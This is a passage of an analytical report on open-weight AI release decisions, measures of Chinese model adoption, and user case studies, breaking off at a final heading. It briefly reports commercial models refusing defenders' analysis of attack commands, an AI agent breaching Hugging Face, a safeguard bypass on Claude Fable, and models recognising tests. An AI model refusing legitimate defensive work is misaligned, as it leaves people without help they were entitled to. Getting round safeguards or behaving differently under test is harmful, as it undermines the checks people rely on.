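Prestige is the main reason to doubt that B stays flat. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that DeepSeek's release showed China was less far behind than the world had thought. To show this, a model has to approach the closed American models, not just beat other open ones. Fear of losing ground may push decisions the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe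 development and faster, riskier development. The study attributes unsafe choices partly to opponents' behaviour, the fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. Because the volunteers were playing a game, the result is better evidence of the direction of the pressure on governments than of its strength.

### API access, delay and safeguards

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One is API access, which keeps the developer in control but wins less influence over people who need their own copy. API access can also fail defenders. Commey recounts that after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the recorded attack commands. The response team finished the analysis on its own copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

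A developer can also delay releasing the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with API access and publishing the weights later if the developer is confident that little danger remains. Another option is to give defenders the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) simulates a contest over software flaws in which each side can attempt one step a week. Attackers must find a flaw and write an exploit. Defenders must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and wait about nine more weeks for everyone to install it.

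When both sides received the same model, moving from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview raised attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely reduced the defenders' losses. Giving only the defenders the stronger model cut the frequency to 0.26. For the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks. That figure is simulated rather than measured, and it relies on estimates by five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, of how often each step would succeed. It also assumes that attackers find no substitute for the new model during the head start.

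Commey drops that assumption. If defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection and attackers take about a year to find a substitute, a one-year head start works 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it works only 11% of the time. A developer that delays while foreign rivals keep publishing may be in the second situation.

Developers can also try to remove dangerous abilities by leaving certain material out of the training data or by training the model to refuse. Further training after download can undo much of either measure, but both still stop people who lack the skill or patience to do that. Suppose half of a 5% risk comes from casual misusers, and safeguards stop 60% of them. The risk falls to 3.5%, and the releaser's expected loss falls from 15 to 10.5, still slightly more than its gain. A safeguard that experts can undo might therefore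 change a close decision, but it does little if most of the danger comes from experts.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and releasing weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access did best in 32% of combinations and releasing weights with safeguards in 33%.

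### Two deciders, uncertain harm and no recall

The basic calculation treats the state and the laboratory as a single decision-maker. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so it may bear only a tiny share of the losses from a disaster. With s = 0.05, its tipping point would be 20%, against 3.3% for a state with s = 0.3 and the same B. If the state can block publication, its lower tipping point determines whether the model is released. Webster says Beijing certainly has that power, and infers that officials did not consider models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. A state that values influence may have a larger B, however. If it valued foreign adoption at 25, its tipping point would rise to 8.3%.

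States also face risks that companies ignore. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that American open models may help adversaries keep pace in AI research. China has the same reason for caution, and a foreign hacker could also turn a Chinese model against Chinese networks. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told the South China Morning Post that China may decide, as the United States has, that models with the most dangerous abilities are too risky to release (Shen, 2026).

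Nobody knows p precisely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use inconsistent baselines, so two of them can reach different answers about the same model. Release may even reduce some dangers. The forum post *when is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that, at the capability it discusses, open weights lower the risk of losing control of AI by helping outside safety researchers and raising public awareness.

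Errors also matter more when several developers can act alone. Suppose five of them have similar models that should all be withheld, and each has a one-in-five chance of wrongly judging the danger acceptable. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one publishes. The others then face the lower marginal risk described above.

Because nobody can recall published weights, waiting can be better even when immediate release looks worthwhile. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average is 3%, so publishing now brings an expected net gain of 10 − 9 = 1. If a few months of API access would reveal which figure is right, the developer could publish only in the 1% case and gain 10 − 3 = 7 half the time, or 3.5 on average. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces the gain by more than 2.5. A developer loses this advantage if it is too impatient to wait or if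 its tests cannot tell the two cases apart. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that testing has become harder because models increasingly recognise tests.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Under the influence-first hypothesis, a government or laboratory accepts more danger to keep foreign users, while under the safety-first hypothesis it gives up those users once a model is too dangerous. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour in several situations.

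| Situation | Influence first | Safety first |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a dangerous ability that no published model has, and an open rival is close | Publishes the weights | Sells API access or withholds the model, even as users leave |
| The closest open rival stops publishing | Slows down or publishes weaker models, since its lead is secure | Changes nothing unless the danger changes |
| The government restricts exports of weights | Decides by country, favouring friendly ones | Decides by tested ability, whatever the country |
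| A small, popular model fails a safety test | Publishes it with removable safeguards | Withholds it |
| Someone uses an open model to cause serious harm | Keeps publishing comparable models | Stops until it has better evidence or defences |

Several common events give little evidence for one hypothesis over the other. A release that follows a comparable rival's fits both, because the rival's release has already lowered the marginal risk. A leader that withholds its best model may be protecting the public, but Habibi's theory predicts the same from a company that simply wants to sell access. A delay when no open rival is close is just as ambiguous, because the leader loses almost no influence by waiting.

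Choices that involve a sacrifice are better evidence. The safety-first view would gain support if a developer withheld a dangerous model while losing users to a close open rival. A government would provide evidence for the influence-first view if it pressed a company to publish a model the company had planned to sell, after tests had found a dangerous ability that no published model had.

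## Downloads, derivatives and usage counts

What a government or company gains by publishing weights depends on how many people adopt them, and nobody can measure that directly. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that people can run an open model on any suitable computer, so no single source records all use. Researchers instead count downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face, the text that one routing service processes, and the models that scientists use in their papers. All of these partial counts show Chinese models gaining quickly since 2024, but they differ widely on how large the gains are.

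### What a download is

Hugging Face records a download when a computer requests certain files belonging to a model. *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, on the Spanish-language news site Diario TI, explains that, as a result, one person or automated tool can generate many downloads and some file formats can count twice. Software firms often run automatic tests whenever a programmer changes the code, and each test may download a small model again.

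Download counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads Qwen once and serves it to thousands of staff adds a single download. Lambert and Brand add that cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models, so use by their customers may never be counted. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from Alibaba's ModelScope.

### The Chinese share

Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads and American developers' models for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The other two-thirds went to models that were not from a known Chinese or American developer.

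In its spring 2026 review, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads from its site at 41%, as Diario TI reports. The review covered a later period, and its figure may also be based on a different selection of models.

Lambert and Brand's selection is clearer, because they publish the list of language models they follow. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that search software can compare passages. These are their cumulative downloads since November 2023, in millions:

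| Developer's region | By March 2025 | By March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 | 1,150 | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 | 723 | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 | 163 | 2.5 times |

China passed the United States in downloads of open-weight models in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. All the other Chinese laboratories together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American figure, so China's lead depends on Alibaba. Lambert and Brand give the overall total as both "over 3 billion" and 2.04 billion, and the regional figures add up to 2.04 billion.

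These download counts assign each model to the country where its publisher has its headquarters. The 4.6 million downloads of a model that DeepSeek made from Meta's Llama 3.3 therefore count toward China's total, while downloads of a Thai company's version of Alibaba's Qwen do not.

### Why the totals for Qwen disagree

On 14 August 2026, Hugging Face published another report, covering the year so far. The next day, Fortune (2026) wrote that Alibaba's open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, attributed the same claim to Hugging Face.

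*Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article republished by CCPIT, China's official trade-promotion body, gives a more careful account. It reports that Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The 3 billion figure is Qwen's cumulative total on all platforms, including ModelScope.

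A rough calculation supports the second version. Lambert and Brand's 942 million includes 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, and Qwen had 87.5 million the previous December. If January's total was between those two, Qwen had 635 to 700 million downloads before 2026 began. Adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion gives about 2.7 billion, which leaves some 300 million for ModelScope and other sites. For the six-month version to be true, at least 955 million downloads would have had to come from other sites in half a year. The calculation is approximate because Hugging Face's count includes kinds of model that Lambert and Brand leave out.

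Counts of Qwen derivatives vary for similar reasons. Diario TI reports that in March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base and more than 200,000 repositories tagged with its name. By August, the count of models based on Qwen had reached 151,448, according to a passage from the August report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. Developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. At that pace, the rise from 113,000 would have taken six or seven months, so the two counts are consistent if the March one used data from around the start of the year. Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 may include other platforms or models that only carry Qwen's name.

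| Count for Qwen | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 942 million | Language models on Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads | 2.045 billion | Hugging Face only, 2026 to August | CCPIT |
| Downloads | Over 3 billion | All platforms, cumulative | CCPIT |
| Derivatives | Over 113,000 | Hugging Face models with a Qwen base, March report | Diario TI |
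| Derivatives | 151,448 | Hugging Face models with a Qwen base, August report | Constellation Research |
| Derivatives | Over 200,000 | Hugging Face repositories tagged "Qwen", March report | Diario TI |
| Derivatives | Over 300,000 | Alibaba's own figure, August | Fortune |

### Small models, old models and test traffic

Most downloads are of very small models. In a commentary on the August data, theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports that, among models that declare their size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%. Among the language models Lambert and Brand count, those with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads.

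An embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, roughly three-quarters as many as the entire Qwen family. It cannot hold a conversation, and few people outside the field have heard of it, but a lot of search software downloads it automatically. Coding agents (AI programs that write and run software) also add to this automated traffic. Hugging Face reports in its data on agents that they have made tens of millions of requests to the site, which is still few compared with the billions of downloads.

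Qwen's lead also comes largely from small models. In February 2026, six versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights drew 32.9 million downloads, compared with 32.8 million for all the models of Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Small models are useful on phones or on a cheap computer in a clinic. Engineers also download them when they need any language model to check that their software runs, and download counts don't distinguish between these uses.

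Large models attract attention but relatively few downloads. Zhang reports that the biggest Chinese open model released each month in 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, while the biggest American one stayed below 130 billion in five of the seven months. Models above 70 billion weights accounted for only 3% of the year's downloads, according to theCUBE Research, and Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that DeepSeek is the most followed organisation on Hugging Face and Qwen the fourth, although DeepSeek had just 128 million cumulative downloads in January 2026.

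The raw counts probably understate how much the large models matter. One copy of a large model on a cloud company's computers can serve thousands of customers. Companies also build products on large models privately. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* mentions that the American company Cursor fine-tuned a large Chinese model to make Composer, the model in its programming tool.

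Lambert and Brand try to correct for size with what they call the Relative Adoption Metric. For a model m, measured t days after its release,

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

D is the model's downloads so far, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest count at the same age among the leading models in size bracket b. Among models with 1 to 5 billion weights, the tenth-highest count after a week was about 24,000 downloads. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 at that age, so it scored about 7 (166,000 / 24,000). After 60 days, the tenth-highest count was 1.5 million.

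On this measure the Chinese lead looks much less uniform. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored about 20, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60 days. Among Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20 after one month and 7 after three. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 to 9.6 over about the same period, while MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 to 0.8. DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. American companies published fewer models, but some of those models gained users faster than most Chinese models of the same size.

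### Derivatives

Fine-tuning a model takes work, so derivatives are better evidence of deliberate choice than downloads. Lambert and Brand identify each derivative's base model from the uploader's label. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and files that only repackage a model for local use. By their count, the share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The share built on European models, mostly Mistral's, fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. Qwen alone accounted for 69% that month, leaving almost none for other Chinese laboratories.

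Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new derivatives in September 2025 were built on Chinese base models. Their figure comes from Lambert and Brand's project, so it is an earlier reading of the same series rather than independent confirmation.

Hugging Face's total of 151,448 Qwen derivatives is a looser count. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the August report, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Alibaba made only 54 of them. If the total includes these conversions, nearly a fifth of Qwen's derivatives involved no new training. The conversions still show that many people want to run Qwen on their own machines.

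The same digest reports that most American open releases with more than 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models. Counting releases by the publisher's country would record them as American and hide this sign of Chinese influence.

Many derivatives have almost no users. In the August data, 85.6% of all models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Five months earlier, Hugging Face had put that share at about half. The share could not have risen that much so quickly, so the two reports probably counted differently. The most valuable derivatives may also be missing from the data, because a hospital that fine-tunes Qwen on its own records, for example, has no reason to post the result.

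### Tokens on OpenRouter

A language model's workload is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The routing service OpenRouter publishes token counts for the requests it handles. A study by OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models handled nearly 30% of those tokens in their best weeks. Headlines reported this as 30% of "global" AI use, although the figure covers only OpenRouter's traffic.

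The study covers one company's traffic. It leaves out people who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps, businesses that buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Alibaba, and everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

Zhang's article repeats the mistake with newer numbers. It puts "global AI model usage" at 69 trillion tokens in the week of 3 to 9 August 2026, of which Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion, just under half. But the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily had calculated both figures from OpenRouter's data, so they cover only that platform. Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones there for fifteen weeks in a row, which is a real achievement but a much smaller one than leading in global usage.

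Lambert and Brand report an even higher Chinese share of tokens on OpenRouter, 72.7% in January 2026, up from 2.8% fourteen months earlier. But they count only open models, excluding closed ones such as Claude and GPT, so it would be wrong to conclude from the lower August figure that Chinese models had lost ground.

Token counts are also biased. A coding agent may read the same long files dozens of times to finish a job, so a few heavy users can outweigh thousands of people asking short questions. But token counts include some activity that downloads miss. Xiaomi's sudden rise on OpenRouter, for example, brought no comparable rise in downloads, because OpenRouter's customers use a copy that somebody else hosts.

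### What scientists use

Counts of research papers offer a check on the other counts because they don't include automated tests. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for the names of language models. It then used classifying software to separate papers that used a model in their research from those that only mentioned one, and to exclude statements about help with writing. In tests, the software judged about 89% of passages correctly. The study found 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026 that used a language model.

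Papers that use a single model family are the best guide to what researchers prefer, since papers that compare models have to include several. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used an open-weight family. Qwen accounted for 22.0% of all single-family papers, Llama for 8.6% and DeepSeek for 3.0%. OpenAI's GPT models were still the most common choice at 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023.

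Dunivin then compared papers by where their authors worked. After adjusting for date and field, 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight family in 2026. Among papers whose first and last authors had no visible link to China, 9.2% did, up from 0.3% in 2023. In this second group, 18.5% of papers used a non-Chinese open-weight family, such as Llama or Gemma, so Chinese models made up only about a third of the group's open-weight choices.

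That is far from the 70% of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data. The two measures cover different activities, and papers appear months after the research. Developers in China may make many of the Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. If so, the derivative figures exaggerate how much foreign developers depend on Qwen.

Dunivin's comparison also has a serious gap. Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone, so the comparison leaves out most of them. Including the missing papers could raise or lower the 9.2% figure.

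### Where the users are, and whether they stay

None of these data sets counts users in the Global South. The Hugging Face, Lambert and Brand, and OpenRouter figures all group models by where their makers are based. Dunivin separates authors linked to China from everyone else, so a university in Nairobi and one in Boston fall into the same group. Zhang quotes a Chinese economist, Liu Gang, as saying that open models have brought "tangible benefits" to farming, education and health care in developing countries. Zhang also mentions that Alibaba supplies business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa through its cloud, but gives no numbers for either claim.

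The counts also show that a model is used, but not whether its users are loyal to it. theCUBE Research argues that a model lasts once engineers have built it into working software, and the age of the most downloaded models fits this. None of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026 came out that year, and The AI Wire reports that thirteen of them date from 2022. But an old model can stay popular because its users have compared the alternatives and prefer it, because switching would cost too much, or because nobody has reviewed a script that downloads it every night.

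A developer's models can be downloaded heavily even when few new projects build on them. Meta's models drew 227 million downloads in 2026, but only 11% of new derivatives used a Meta base in February. Much of Llama's traffic may come from decisions that engineers made in 2024. A similar decline for Qwen could go unnoticed in its billions of downloads for a year or more, and would probably appear first in its share of new projects.

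## Who builds on Chinese models, and why

Individual projects give better evidence than download counts of why a team in Kampala or Singapore picked one base model over another, and of whether it took anything else from the same supplier. Some teams took only the weights. Others also had help from Chinese researchers, rented Chinese servers or planned to install Chinese processors.

| Project | Country | Announced | Base model | Other Chinese involvement |
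|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvast AI cloud | Malaysia | May 2025 | DeepSeek | Huawei processors and a data zone linked to Shanghai, both planned |
| NurAI | Malaysia | August 2025 | DeepSeek | Researchers |
| Sunflower | Uganda | October 2025 | Qwen 3 | None named |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 | Singapore | November 2025 | Qwen3-32B | Technical support and training text from Alibaba |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Japan | March 2026 | DeepSeek V3 | None reported |

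### Uganda: only the weights

Ugandans speak about 40 languages, and commercial developers tend to start with the languages that have the most speakers. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, set out to cover nearly all of them with one family of models. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team digitised out-of-print books and dictionaries and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station. The team trained Qwen 3 on about 750 million characters of text, then trained it to follow instructions, especially requests to translate. The main training stage took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors for the 32-billion-weight version, and six hours on four for the 14-billion-weight version.

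Professional translators put 100 English sentences, on subjects such as banking, farming and childbirth, into 31 Ugandan languages. Sunbird then scored each model from 0 to 1 by how closely its translations matched the human ones, character by character. Translating into English, the larger Sunflower model averaged 0.435, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.408 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 0.354. Sunflower had the best overall score in 24 of the 31 languages. Sunbird designed and ran this test itself, and Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since. Sunflower was much weaker outside translation, scoring 41.7% on a general-knowledge test in three African languages, against 64.8% for GPT-4o.

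Akera and colleagues do not explain why they chose Qwen, and the reason is not clear from their results. Before the extra training, Qwen 3 averaged 0.192 on the same scale, below the 0.227 of Google's similarly sized Gemma 3, although Qwen did better on a second measure that compares whole words. Training on Sunbird's text then raised Qwen's score to 0.400. Sunflower's ability in Ugandan languages therefore came mostly from text Sunbird had collected, which could also be used to train another model. The team did not train Gemma on it, so it is unclear which base model would have worked better. Crane AI Labs, also in Uganda, chose Gemma for its Swahili model.

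Sunbird would lose little by switching from Alibaba's model to another. The American Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the work, the processors were American, and the team names no Chinese cloud or training programme. To switch, Sunbird would have to repeat about 88 processor-hours of main training and some shorter stages, then ask volunteer speakers to test the result again.

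### Singapore: two suppliers at once

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes a family of models called SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). TechNode (2025) reported in November that the programme had switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba provided technical support for the new version, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, and said it was trained on an extra 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation, in which the model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025), it could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

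The headline about a switch from Meta to Alibaba left out Google. AI Singapore also built a version of SEA-LION v4 on Google's Gemma 3, using Google Cloud's training computers and advice from its staff. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* lists Gemma's attractions as its ability to handle images, long documents and many languages, and to call other software. The Gemma version probably came first, because Akera and colleagues had cited a SEA-LION v4 with 27 billion weights by early October. Alibaba and Google both helped with the work, then publicised it as a success for their own models.

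One national programme's experience is good evidence against lock-in. It had used Meta's models, but it added two other suppliers within a few months and could reuse its regional data and tests with each new base model.

The programme's ties to Qwen have grown since then. It released a Qwen-based model for images in December 2025, and in May 2026 it released a version 4.5 model built with two Alibaba models. According to the model's public description, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team started from Qwen3.6-27B and trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, in this case the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5. Singapore's National Research Foundation funded the project, and AI Singapore published the result under the permissive MIT licence. It warned that it had not aligned the model for safety, leaving that work to whoever uses it. The team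 still used another supplier's model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, to judge the model's conversations.

### Malaysia: a model, chips and a reversal

The organisers of Malaysia's best-known DeepSeek project planned to bring in Huawei processors and set up a data zone shared with Shanghai, as well as using the model. On 19 May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would be the first country to run a certain class of servers with Huawei's Ascend processors "at national scale". A local company, Skyvast, would operate them with Huawei and Leadyo, a Chinese chip-testing firm. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reports that the partners put $100 million into cloud infrastructure and the data zone, and set aside $60 million for processors. They planned to have 3,000 processors by 2026. The data zone would link two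 sites in Malaysia with Lingang in Shanghai, according to The Vibes.

Teo justified the project on grounds of sovereignty. According to TrendForce (2025), which summarised Malaysian press reports, she argued that the country no longer needed overseas clouds because companies now developed and managed everything from servers to AI software locally. Malaysians would have controlled the buildings and the data, and the project could have reduced their dependence on overseas clouds, but they would have depended on Huawei for processors, the software that runs on them, and repairs.

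A day after the launch, Malaysia distanced itself from the announcement. The trade ministry said the project was "not part of any official or national programme". David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had pointed to the launch as a sign of China's growing reach, while Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, according to Malay Mail (2025). Officials gave no reason for withdrawing the minister's remarks. The timing suggests American pressure but does not prove it.

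Skyvast could still continue as a private business. News Hub Asia's undated *Huawei Malaysia forms AI collaborations with local players* describes a ceremony, attended by Malaysia's digital minister, for an agreement between Huawei and Skyvast to promote a "Sovereign AI Cloud" on Ascend processors. It is unclear whether Skyvast ever installed the 3,000 processors.

DeepSeek reached Malaysian users through NurAI, a chatbot that the Malaysian company Zetrix AI launched in August 2025 to give Muslims guidance in Malay, Indonesian, Arabic and English. In Bernama's *Malaysia Launches NurAI, World's First Shariah-Compliant LLM Application* (2025), the deputy prime minister presents it as an answer to errors about Islamic rulings on Western platforms. Such errors are a good reason to want a model that a local company can alter, but a weaker reason to choose a Chinese one, because Zetrix could also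 have altered Llama or Gemma.

Besides using Chinese weights, NurAI received technical help from Chinese researchers through a body called the ASEAN–China AI Lab, according to Salaam Gateway's *Malaysia’s Zetrix AI launches first Shariah-aligned large language model*. In November 2026, Zetrix and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state research institute, launched a service called Know Your Agent. It aims to improve trust and accountability when people use AI agents, according to Mazlan (2026) in *Zetrix AI, CAICT lancar perkhidmatan KYA*. If Malaysian banks or ministries came to require such checks, a Chinese institute would have helped write them, even for agents that ran on non-Chinese models.

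Zetrix has also looked outside China for funding. The Business Times' *Malaysia's Zetrix raises funds, plans to list AI unit on Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the World Bank's investment arm put about $40 million into the company in February 2026 and that Zetrix planned to list its AI unit on Nasdaq. That November, the company confirmed that it had missed a 25 million ringgit payment on an Islamic bond and promised to settle quickly, according to The Star's *Zetrix AI confirms RM25mil sukuk default, pledges quick settlement* (2026). Anyone who depends on NurAI therefore has to worry about Zetrix's finances as well as DeepSeek's plans.

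### Indonesia: price and rented servers

Price seems to matter most to Indonesian developers. Christian Guntur Lebang of the Jakarta think tank Lab45 told The Wire China that they consider Anthropic's Claude the better model, but "they will always pick the cheapest one." This is one observer's impression, but it fits a country that, unlike Singapore, has no well-funded state programme to test models and publish a local version. Indonesia also has no clear, enforceable AI rules, and its government has handed the drafting of its AI framework to a non-governmental organisation, Korika.

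Chinese cloud companies have been courting these customers. Huawei and Alibaba advertise their models along the corridors of Jakarta's main airport. Huawei Cloud claims more than 300 partners in Indonesia and planned to add a fourth cluster of data centres there in 2026. Computer Weekly reports that the technology group GoTo has moved half of its infrastructure to Alibaba's cloud. That move covered general computing, and nothing shows that Qwen prompted it. Companies may instead be using Qwen because they already rent Alibaba's servers.

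A developer who chooses the cheapest option may never download the weights. DeepSeek and its rivals sell cheap API access, which gives the customer no more independence than a closed American model would. Z.ai earned more in Southeast Asia than in any other region outside China in the first half of 2025. Such income is better evidence of a continuing commercial relationship than downloads are.

Alteredverse, a Singaporean start-up that creates virtual worlds, shows how free weights can lead to a paid service. It runs Qwen on its own servers while it tests its products. Its chief executive, Alvin Yap, says it may move the models to Alibaba's cloud once a product goes public, where it would pay for the cloud service but not for the model. Yap estimates that Alibaba's servers have cut the company's costs by 70 to 80%. His engineers chose Qwen over Meta's models because they thought it gave characters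 more personality, but they prefer Anthropic's Claude Code for writing software. Yap guesses that about half of Singapore's AI developers test both Chinese and Western models, and the other half use only Western ones.

Huawei now sells access to GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen models through a single service across Asia Pacific, according to Malaysian Business' *Huawei Cloud MaaS grand launch across Asia Pacific*. A customer could therefore switch models repeatedly while staying on Huawei's cloud.

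Chinese cloud companies also try to attract developers with training and contests. When Tencent Cloud (2026) announced its first group of data centres in Malaysia, it also promised to work with a Malaysian university to train more than 1,000 people. Alibaba has launched a worldwide contest in which developers build AI agents on its Qwen Cloud. American companies compete in the same way, as Google's help for AI Singapore shows.

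### Japan, and whether this is a Global South story

In March 2026 the Japanese e-commerce group Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as the largest model in Japan, partly funded by Geniac, the government's national AI programme. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Geniac also helped fund a model from the Japanese company Abeja that uses Qwen. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, which describes both models, argues that any country without a leading AI laboratory has to build on somebody else's model. The article presents open weights as a source of influence for Beijing, but it does not claim that Rakuten bought Chinese services or explain why the company chose DeepSeek.

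Developers in rich countries, including Japan, Singapore and South Korea, have turned to Chinese base models. In the United States, Cursor built its programming model on one. These users have little in common with a Ugandan translation project except that none of them wanted to train a large model from scratch. Chinese officials address the "Global South", but that term is a less accurate description of who uses the weights.

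A company's budget affects how it runs the model it chooses. Rakuten can afford to run a very large model itself, while a small company in Jakarta will probably rent access to one. Using the same DeepSeek weights could therefore leave the Jakarta company more dependent on a Chinese company than Rakuten would be.

### Price, size and control

Some of the reasons users give for choosing Chinese models conflict. Shee Tze Jin of Entermind AI, a Malaysian consultancy, told The Wire China that his firm wants the biggest model available and that no Western developer offers one openly. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion weights, against 31 billion for Google's Gemma 4 and about 120 billion for the larger of OpenAI's open models. But most firms will have to rent computers to run a model as large as V4, so they give up much of the control that open weights offer.

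Language coverage explains less about why developers choose Chinese models than it might seem to. Alibaba advertises Qwen3's wide range of languages, but the unmodified model did badly on most Ugandan languages. Google also promotes Gemma for its many languages, and a team with its own local data can fix many gaps in either model.

Control is the clearest reason to choose an open model over a closed one. Foong Chee Mun, who runs the AI laboratory of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, says that governments see open source as "something that you can control", whereas a closed system always remains under its creator's control. His view does not commit him to Chinese suppliers, since YTL builds its AI infrastructure with Nvidia. A government that wants to run a model on its own machines gets the same control from Gemma as from a Qwen model of similar size. Chinese developers offer more models to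 choose from, and their largest are much larger.

### The shutdown of June 2026

American policy soon gave users a reason to fear being cut off. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched only days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the company had to turn both models off for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

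The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that helped users find software flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* points out that US controls had until then mostly covered chips and chipmaking tools.

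On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Some foreign customers had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic reopened it to selected US organisations and said it was still working with the government on access for others, including international partners, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

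A company in Jakarta that had built its product on Fable lost access to the model within hours, through no fault of its own. A hospital with its own copy of a Qwen derivative would not have been affected. Anthropic's customers could still go back to an older Claude model or switch to a competitor, but the interruption showed that one government can stop a commercial AI service across the world without giving warning or publishing its reasons.

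The shutdown cannot have influenced the projects described above, because they all chose their models before it happened. It is also a stronger argument for open weights than for Chinese models. A downloaded copy of Gemma would have kept working too, while Beijing could issue a similar order affecting customers of DeepSeek's API or Huawei's cloud. Open weights also have a safety drawback, because the government could not have switched off an open version of Fable, however serious the flaw in its safeguards.

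### If the next models are closed

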